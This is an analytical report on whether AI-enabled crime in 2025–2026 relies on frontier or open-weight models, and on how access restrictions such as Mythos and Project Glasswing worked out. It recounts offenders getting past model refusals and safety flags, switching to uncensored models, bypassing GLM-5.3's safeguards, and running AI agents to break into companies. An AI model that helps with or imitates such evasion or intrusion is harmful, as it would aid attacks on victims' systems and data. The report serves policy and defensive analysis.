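Several developers of closed models report the misuse they find among their customers, but nobody monitors open-weight models on private computers. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that users can also disable watermarks, which might otherwise link a crime to a particular model. An investigator who recovers a phishing email will therefore rarely know which model, if any, wrote it.

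Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company found, not as typical misuse. This selection will tend to make offenders look more capable than they usually are.

Evidence from outside the developers is skewed in a similar way. Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's security research group, studied prompt logs and other files that criminals had left exposed. The hackers mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But the logs came from machines running programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people mostly use with closed models. A search for those logs will mainly find users of closed models, and careless people more often than careful ones.

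A simple correction shows how much the bias could matter. If a closed-model case is k times as likely to enter the record as an open-weight case, then

true ratio of closed to open-weight cases = recorded ratio / k

Suppose 90 of 100 recorded cases involve closed models and the other 10 involve open ones. If misuse of a closed model is 3 times as likely to be recorded as misuse of an open one, closed models account for 75% of all cases. If it is 20 times as likely, they account for only 31%. Nobody has measured this ratio, so we can't determine from counts of recorded cases which type of model offenders use more. Individual cases are more informative because they can show how capable a model the crime required and what the offender did when a model refused to help.

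### A novice with a stolen Claude installation

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, from June 2026, contains one of the most detailed public records of a single attacker. The intruder used a hacked server as a base for further attacks, and the server's owner copied the intruder's files. They contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, programs that let a model run commands on a computer. The sessions used Claude Opus 4.5 and a coding version of GPT-5.2. The files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

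The attacker seems to have had little skill. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave vague instructions and left Claude to research exposed services, find possible flaws, write exploit code and collect the data. He also edited his CV on the hacked server, which revealed his name and where he lived.

The safeguards barely slowed him down. Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex one, or fewer than one per hundred sessions, and he got past all of them. Most of the flags came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Help Net Security notes that nothing in the logs confirms he made any money.

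The attacker may have used Claude simply because it was available, rather than for its ability. He broke into a web developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole Claude installation to his own machine two weeks later. For a time, he and the developer were both using it. Opus 4.5 was then less than three months old, and Anthropic released its successor that same month, so the attacker had a model close to the frontier.

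Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that by June the attacker could have reached the same level of automation with an open-weight model like Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers. OALABS Research also thought that a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably repeat the attacks, but neither Uren nor OALABS tested this.

AISI's July tests support part of the claim, since DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks and GLM-5.2 matched it on the long attack. But both are far too large to run on an ordinary desktop computer, so an attacker would have to rent them.

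Uren also makes concessions that weaken his case. He says that Kimi 2.5 was worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at finding and exploiting flaws, that offenders can't simply ask open-weight models to carry out fully automated campaigns, and that the models speed up the work of expert users. The attacker in this case was not an expert, so he would have had little idea how to help when a model got stuck. A slightly less reliable model could therefore have failed against many of his victims.

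Uren was therefore probably right in June about large open-weight models run on rented hardware, but premature about models that run on a desktop computer. He may be right about both by now, because Epoch AI estimates that small models match the frontier within a year, and Opus 4.5 turned a year old in November 2026. That estimate is based on general benchmarks, though, and small models may take longer to match the frontier at hacking.

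### The latest threat reports

Anthropic has reported on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described what it believes is the first real case of an AI-built exploit for a flaw the software's makers did not know about. OpenAI has published more about fraud and propaganda. Its recent cases include those in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and a Russian operation that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises.

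| Reported by | Offender | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Russian espionage group | Claude | Phishing, stealing email, and rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it |
| Anthropic | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Claude | Searching apps for passwords, stealing customer data and extortion |
| Anthropic | Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Claude | Searching for unknown flaws in security products, and attempted break-ins |
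| Anthropic | One French-speaking political hacker | Claude | Breaking into websites of parties, media and think tanks |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Criminal group | Unknown | Exploiting a previously unknown flaw |
| OpenAI | Scam network, probably in Cambodia | ChatGPT and other access to OpenAI's models | Romance fraud |
| OpenAI | Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT, and reportedly DeepSeek and Qwen | Planning and reporting on propaganda |
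| Bot Mutiny | Russian operation behind a fake think tank | ChatGPT | Mainly internal reports |

Anthropic reports only one case of misuse involving its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that was illicit distillation. This seems at first to support the baseline hypothesis. The bias towards closed models can't explain why there aren't more cases, because Anthropic can monitor its strong models as well as its weak ones.

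But the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Opus was the strongest line Anthropic sold to the public for most of those nine months. Fable went on sale only in June, and Mythos has never been open to everyone. Both also have stricter safeguards against hacking, which Anthropic says make them much less useful for harm. Fable may therefore be absent from the cases because offenders didn't need it, because they couldn't get it to help them, or because investigators hadn't yet caught anyone who did.

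Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen or exposed credentials, which the affiliates collected in bulk, and required no previously unknown flaws. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in them. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of that work. The models made a familiar kind of crime faster and larger in scale, and the open-weight models that AISI tested in July seem capable of much of it.

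### Has anyone needed the frontier?

The best evidence for the frontier hypothesis comes from cases where offenders looked for new flaws. IT Brew (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI saw no sign that attackers were using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities. Within a year, Anthropic and Google had both described offenders who used AI to find or exploit undocumented flaws.

The Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report ran Claude around the clock to search for flaws in security software and network equipment. Claude took the programs apart, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's laboratory. One of the automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in one month. The group also confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were computer science undergraduates,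 although one had interned at a security company.

The French-speaking hacker, working alone, developed an exploit with Claude's help for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it successfully against at least four sites. In the same operation, the hacker used a separate weakness to take about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

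Google's case is harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but their mistakes probably hindered them. Google doesn't believe they used its Gemini model, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If they used another closed model, the case suggests that new abilities reach criminals through the frontier. If they used an open-weight model, it suggests that the baseline could already produce working exploits for unknown flaws by May.

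There is strong evidence that at least one offender thought a better model was worth considerable effort. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies tricked an AI company's testing system into handing over its access keys, which customers use to run models through a developer's service. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, saying the aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. The case doesn't show that the better model would have increased the harm.

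Stolen access alone is weaker evidence that offenders choose models for their capability. The political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates switched their attacks to victims' keys whenever they found any. Anthropic points out that an attacker can sell a stolen key, use it to run computing at the victim's expense and make the activity look like someone else's. The attacker would have all three advantages even if the key only gave access to a mediocre model.

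The spread of hacking methods fits a mixture of the two hypotheses. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and got into a few. By the spring of 2026, a lone political hacker was running a campaign with several AI agents. Anthropic now sees the same method among every class of attacker it investigates. A well-resourced group had the capability first, and individuals had it about half a year later. That delay is close to the usual lag between closed and open-weight models, but here the capability spread through closed models.

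### How much the user's skill matters

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Cisco Talos found that an offender's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. These findings differ partly because Anthropic picked out notable operations, while Talos also looked at unsuccessful projects.

One novice in the Talos study used a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic. They seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions, but struggled to keep the software working and had to argue with the model over fixes. A more experienced operator had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. A Chinese-speaking user's model took more than 4,200 actions against streaming and AI services. The model found a way to watch recordings without paying, but failed to take over a server.

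Skilled users did much better than the novices. The operators of a system called Hephaestus divided whole attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents and broke into organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, with no human action during the attacks. The same models were available to the novices. A better model may therefore improve the attacks a novice can manage without bringing them close to an expert's.

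Knowing that criminals commonly use AI for a task doesn't establish how capable a model they need for it. Of 832 accounts Anthropic analysed after banning them for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Malware ranges from crude password stealers to programs that evade professional defenders. State-backed groups have also used Gemini for ordinary tasks such as researching targets, writing phishing messages and correcting code, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026).

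### What offenders do when a model refuses

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker in China who had tried several models, including American ones, and settled on DeepSeek for automated attacks. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option.

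The automated attacks failed. Given one instruction, DeepSeek picked a recently disclosed flaw, searched for exposed systems and tried a public exploit. When that didn't work, it researched other flaws and targeted a more widely used program, with about 25,000 exposed installations in China. It sampled roughly 100 and found three running vulnerable versions, but their settings blocked the exploit. Meanwhile, the hacker manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

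A stronger model using the same exploits would have met the same obstacles. It might have chosen better targets or found a flaw that the settings didn't block, but there is no way to tell from the logs. The hacker seems to have wanted a closed model and used DeepSeek instead, so the case isn't straightforward support for the baseline hypothesis.

The hacker also used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, which the company could have monitored. Whether misuse of an open-weight model leaves a record with its developer depends on where the model runs.

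A Spanish-speaking criminal in the Talos study had more success after switching to an uncensored model. The criminal was targeting small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency, and had lost a lot of time trying to persuade a model that refused to help. The uncensored model did the work quickly. In at least one case it copied an app's database, which held details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. Some of the apps had elementary mistakes, such as a developer setting that let anyone bypass the login, so a model didn't need to be very good to exploit them.

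Attackers don't always need to switch models, because many of their requests are never refused. Talos found that the models' safeguards gave little protection overall. Some attackers did switch after a refusal, so a refusal can delay an attacker, and perhaps lower the quality of the result, without preventing the crime.

A case from OpenAI provides rare evidence of use that no developer could see. In October 2025 someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

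Other reports from this person described hundreds of staff running propaganda operations, who preferred to run AI models on their own computers. One claimed that teams in a single province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI learned of this only because the person wanted help with the reports, and it couldn't confirm the claim. If the claim is true, a large state organisation was trying open-weight models that were already about a year old.

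### Scams and propaganda in text

Fraud networks use chatbots mainly to write and translate. A scam network in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men on social media. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where human workers used ChatGPT to write affectionate messages and demand larger and larger payments. The workers' messages suggest that the network targeted hundreds of men at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

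Another network, also probably in Cambodia, posed as lawyers and American officials and promised to recover money that victims had lost in earlier scams. It used ChatGPT most often for translation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar work by networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports another Cambodian case in August 2026, involving romance fraud, fake investments and fake police.

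Open-weight models could translate and write such messages long before these cases. The scammers probably used ChatGPT because it was familiar and easy to use. Some made little effort to hide, including one worker who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. A ban would inconvenience such a network, but the network could switch to an open-weight model without losing much quality.

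Propagandists have been limited more by how many people they can reach than by how capable their models are. OpenAI observed that some posts in one AI-generated batch received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, largely because some of the accounts posting them were more popular. The campaign against Takaichi used hashtags and cartoons, but its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

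Two other Chinese networks used ChatGPT to make comments and cartoons about American technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put their impact in the lowest category on its scale, and most posts got little or no engagement. OpenAI couldn't say why the operators had chosen an American model over a Chinese one.

By contrast, the Russian operation in Latin America reached Category 5, the highest OpenAI had recorded for any operation it disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material. Bot Mutiny adds that staff at the fake think tank apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Real people gave the operation credibility that a more persuasive model might not have.

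These cases are consistent with the experiments in which AI changed people's opinions by several points. Participants in those experiments had agreed to talk to the model, while a propagandist has to get someone's attention before a more persuasive message can have any effect.

### Cloned voices and faces

The scale of voice-cloning fraud is uncertain because victims, like the listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues, often can't tell whether a voice was cloned. In 2023 the security company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 people in seven countries, and one in ten said a scammer had targeted them with a cloned voice. Some of these people may have heard an ordinary impostor, and other respondents may have heard a clone without realising it. McAfee also sells protection against scams, so its figure is a weak basis for estimating the number of crimes.

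Cases where investigators identified the tool are more useful. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The man who made the recording with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. ElevenLabs suspended the account used to make it, but only after the calls had gone out.

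This crime required neither a frontier laboratory's best model nor technical skill. The user chose a cheap, convenient commercial service, and its safeguards didn't stop the recording. The service's voice was good enough for a recorded telephone message almost three years ago, and people can now run voice-cloning models at home.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products in 2025. Four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. Someone who wants to clone a relative's voice may therefore have no reason to install an open-weight model.

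Fake video has also been used in fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. Public accounts don't identify the software, but the best video generators at the time were much worse than today's. The fraudsters' knowledge of the company and a plausible reason for the payments may have mattered as much as the quality of the video.

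### Sexual images and the Grok scandal

The record for sexual images depends less on what developers can see, because the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts images whichever model made them. The IWF is a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 it found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of these and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under British law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then generate images offline, where nobody could detect them.

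Video followed later. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Companies were already selling closed video generators before the rise, but these had safeguards. Open-weight video models improved greatly during 2025, and IWF analysts saw signs that offenders were adapting freely available ones. The timing fits the baseline hypothesis, but part of the increase could reflect better searching, and the IWF can't count videos that offenders kept to themselves.

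Offenders also target adults. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable adaptations of image models that imitated identifiable people, of which 96% imitated women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Making an adaptation required as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Download counts don't measure how many images people made, but they are direct evidence of widespread interest in using open-weight models for this purpose.

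Customers of "nudification" apps upload a photograph of a clothed person and receive a fake nude. In 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had together received more than 200 million visits in six months. The sites rarely disclose which models they use, but many probably use open-weight ones, because the developer of a closed model could refuse the requests and cut off the operator's account. Customers use the model through a website, so the operator could still block abusive uploads or keep records of them.

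The Grok scandal showed how much harm one widely used product could add. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

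That is about 190 images a minute. The estimate includes people in swimwear and doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images Grok generated from scratch, so the number of victims could be much lower. The New York Times separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

OpenAI and Google had better image models than Grok, but with stricter safeguards. Anyone with a suitable graphics card had also been able to make similar images at home for years. Grok was free, required no technical skill and placed the image under the victim's post. X limited Grok's public image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced further blocks within a week.

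Researchers could count Grok's images because they were public, while images made at home or through a private app leave no comparable trail. Grok's share of all sexual deepfakes was therefore smaller than the coverage might suggest. But the sudden increase on X did come from people using Grok.

### Sorting the cases

An offender may have used a much more capable model than the crime required, so the table classifies each case by the capability it seems to have needed.

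| Cases | What offenders needed | Hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws in security software | A model at or near the frontier in early 2026 | Frontier, tentatively |
| Breaking into poorly defended companies and apps | A good agent, which open-weight models can now probably provide | Frontier at first, then baseline |
| Text scams and propaganda | Baseline capability | Baseline |
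| Voice fraud | Baseline capability, often through a commercial service with weak checks | Baseline |
| Sexual images made at home or through apps | Adapted open-weight models | Baseline |
| Sexual images made with Grok | A convenient product with weak safeguards | Baseline, but convenience determined the scale |

A complete record would probably strengthen the baseline hypothesis for fraud, propaganda and sexual images, because the missing cases should mostly involve open-weight models or small services that don't publish reports. The frontier hypothesis would be right about these crimes only if offenders with the best models were doing much more harm than everyone else without being noticed. Nothing in the published cases suggests this, and the offenders in them often succeeded with models far from the best.

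The Grok case complicates the baseline hypothesis. The necessary capability had been free for years, yet abuse rose sharply when a popular product made it easier. A forecast based only on when a capability becomes available would have missed that increase.

Reporting bias could more easily change the conclusion about hacking, in either direction. The evidence that offenders needed a frontier model to find new flaws comes from very few cases, and nobody has publicly identified the model used in the Google case. A single well-documented campaign in which offenders found such flaws with an open-weight model would seriously weaken that evidence. But skilled groups are better at avoiding detection, and an intelligence service could run a model that no outside developer monitors, so some of the most capable misuse may also be missing from the records.

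The number of cases is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose that 5 of every 100 break-ins need a frontier model, and that each of those does 20 times as much damage as each of the others. Those five would cause 51% of the total damage. Published reports often give the number of victims or stolen records but rarely the financial loss, so nobody can yet make this calculation with real figures.

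## What happened when access to the strongest models was restricted

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Z.ai and the US government all restricted access to strong models, mostly out of concern about hacking. These restrictions should have postponed some harm if misuse follows the frontier, but very little if it follows the baseline. Nobody released a matching model without restrictions, so each episode is only a case report. The cases still show who kept access, how soon other people could get something similar, and what legitimate users lost.

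### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good model. Anthropic lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

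Quartz (2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to the restricted model through an outside vendor's systems on the day of the announcement.

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Repairs were much slower in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them, found that 1,587 were real and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

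If the reviewers' results hold for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flagged flaws are serious, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of that estimated total. That share was bound to rise, because most of the reports were recent. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

Extra time therefore helps only to the extent that defenders use it to make repairs. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws a month and maintainers can fix 400. After five months they have fixed 2,000, leaving 3,000 known flaws open. Another month of restriction would let them fix 400 more, but doubling the search speed would not increase that number.

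Defenders could also do some of this work without the restricted model. Businesses used Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks through Anthropic's code-scanning product. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers to patch it.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most about 0.1% of that number.

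### Fable and Mythos: one model at one price

A week later Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic lifts some of them in Mythos for approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

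Version 5.2 keeps this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at the same price. Anyone with a bank card can buy Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2 and show that they do legitimate security or biomedical work. Buyers without approval can't get Mythos 5.2, however much they are willing to pay.

Price was more of an obstacle in April, when Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, as Quartz reported. That averages $50 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Seven months later, the same average for Mythos 5.2 is $16. The restricted model is now about two-thirds cheaper, but users still need permission to use it.

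When Fable's filters flag a request as risky, a weaker Opus model answers it instead. Since September, customers have been able to use Fable to look for software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. But Opus still handles requests to write exploits, run penetration tests (authorized attacks on a client's systems), or search for flaws in a program without its source code. It also handles life sciences research questions.

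The same document gives a rough measure of how much capability honest users lose because of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the difference.

False alarms are hard to avoid when few users are criminals. At launch, Anthropic said only that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filters catch it while flagging only 1% of sessions, 99 of the 100 flagged sessions belong to honest users. Anthropic has since cut false alarms from the cybersecurity filters by 60%. Fable 5 also reduced customers' privacy, because Anthropic kept their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. Eligible businesses have been able to avoid this since September.

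Vetting also affects models below the frontier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams have to apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Safeguards can hinder the victim of an attack in an emergency. In July Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, was investigating a break-in by an OpenAI agent. Axios reported that the safeguards on American frontier models prevented them from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was weaker but more useful in this case.

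### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

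*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, helps explain why an order about foreigners affected Americans too. Checking the nationality of everyone who logs in would not be enough, because many companies build the model into their own software. A coding tool or sales platform might send the model a request on behalf of a foreign employee Anthropic doesn't know about. The firm describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

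The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the reported bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few simple, known flaws, which models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. It added that no safeguard in the industry is perfect, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

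Outsiders have mostly had to rely on Anthropic's account of the bypass, because the company says the government's letter gave no details. If that account is right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could do the same things with other commercially available models.

Defenders also lost access. Two days after the order, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Google and Zoom asked the government to lift it, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the order reduced the time left to build defences, which was already running out. She also warned that such a blunt restriction could split security teams that include foreign staff and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

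In late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable returned worldwide around 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Anthropic also proposed that the industry adopt a common scale for how serious a bypass is.

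Access for foreign defenders seems to have taken longer to recover. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries in June, but only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September. The company said it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's release pause

OpenAI also vets users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most capable hacking model. On 23 June, while the directive was in force, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made the model more capable and more permissive, and that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Defenders approved by OpenAI could therefore use a model at least comparable to the one the government had suspended. Those who had applied only to Anthropic would have needed to go through vetting again with OpenAI.

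Google's restriction kept the best general-purpose model from the public for a shorter time, less than two weeks. In late October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, and the model immediately took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Twelve days later, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale, and by mid-November Fable 5.2 held first place.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the most recent restriction, a pause in the general release of new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, have "employee-like access" to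 the company's models.

The six-week delay in that headline is separate from the release pause. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Customers can still buy the current models. The release pause has no fixed end date, and the public can't compare the withheld models with those on sale. If a competitor releases an equally good model, the pause will no longer protect the public from that level of capability and will mainly cost Anthropic sales.

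### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was better at hacking than the company had expected. Selected security partners got access first, while Z.ai tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The company planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users after the release. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

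The weights came out on 28 August and need at least 217 GB to run, according to *GLM-5.3* by the German news site KIberblick. That is far beyond a home computer, but a criminal can rent the hardware. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the published model, so it could enforce the verified-user restriction only on its own service.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the new safeguards made little difference. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. The result is plausible because users can remove refusals from any open-weight model, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to draw attention to this weakness.

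Two weeks was also a short time for defenders. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Z.ai's partners would have had to find and report a flaw almost immediately for a patch to be ready when the weights came out, and users would still have needed to install the patch.

Some of the work done with Z.ai's models was useful, though. The company claims the models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Honest users lost only two weeks of access to the weights, far less than they lose under a permanent vetting scheme.

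The delay did not satisfy everyone. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned three days after the announcement about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the frontier.

### How soon something similar was free

A restriction stops protecting people when it ends or when an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere. The table gives the dates when anyone could first download a similar model and run it without safeguards.

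| Restriction | Who kept access | How long it lasted | Similar model free to download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Two months until Fable 5; vetting for Mythos continues | August 2026 by Anthropic's account, probably 2027 by the general trend |
| US directive, June 2026 | Nobody at first, then over 100 American organisations | About 19 days | Not before it ended |
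| GLM-5.3 weights, August 2026 | Selected security partners | 14 days | Not before it ended |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Selected users | Unclear, but a better model was on sale after 12 days | Not by early December |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Anthropic staff and outside evaluators | No end date | Unknown |

The uncertainty about Mythos Preview matters most, because access to it was restricted to give defenders a head start. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had "now arrived", naming GLM-5.3. If they are right, the head start lasted just under five months. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months, so the first open-weight one arrived sooner than it expected.

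Epoch AI's figures suggest a longer head start. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry rates GLM-5.3 as equal to the best closed models of early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview. If the usual lag holds, open-weight models won't match Mythos Preview until sometime between March and June 2027.

Both assessments could be right, because they measure different things. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Epoch AI's hacking index also reflects how often a model succeeds and how difficult a target it can handle. In Z.ai's own timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-building tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. An attacker who needs one working exploit and can make repeated attempts may already have an adequate substitute, but one who needs reliable results against a well-defended target may have to wait until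 2027.

The June suspension used up part of this head start. American organisations that relied on Mythos 5 lost between ten days and just over two weeks, roughly a tenth of the five months in Anthropic's estimate. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after the order. CAISI found it only about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February, so it did not replace Fable 5. But attackers could download it freely while defenders waited for Fable 5 to return.

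### Useful time or concentrated power

The case for restrictions is strongest where defenders control the software they are fixing. Mozilla could patch Firefox as soon as it confirmed a flaw, so it fixed hundreds of flaws in just a few months with a better model. Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. These patches keep protecting users who install them, even after attackers get a similar model.

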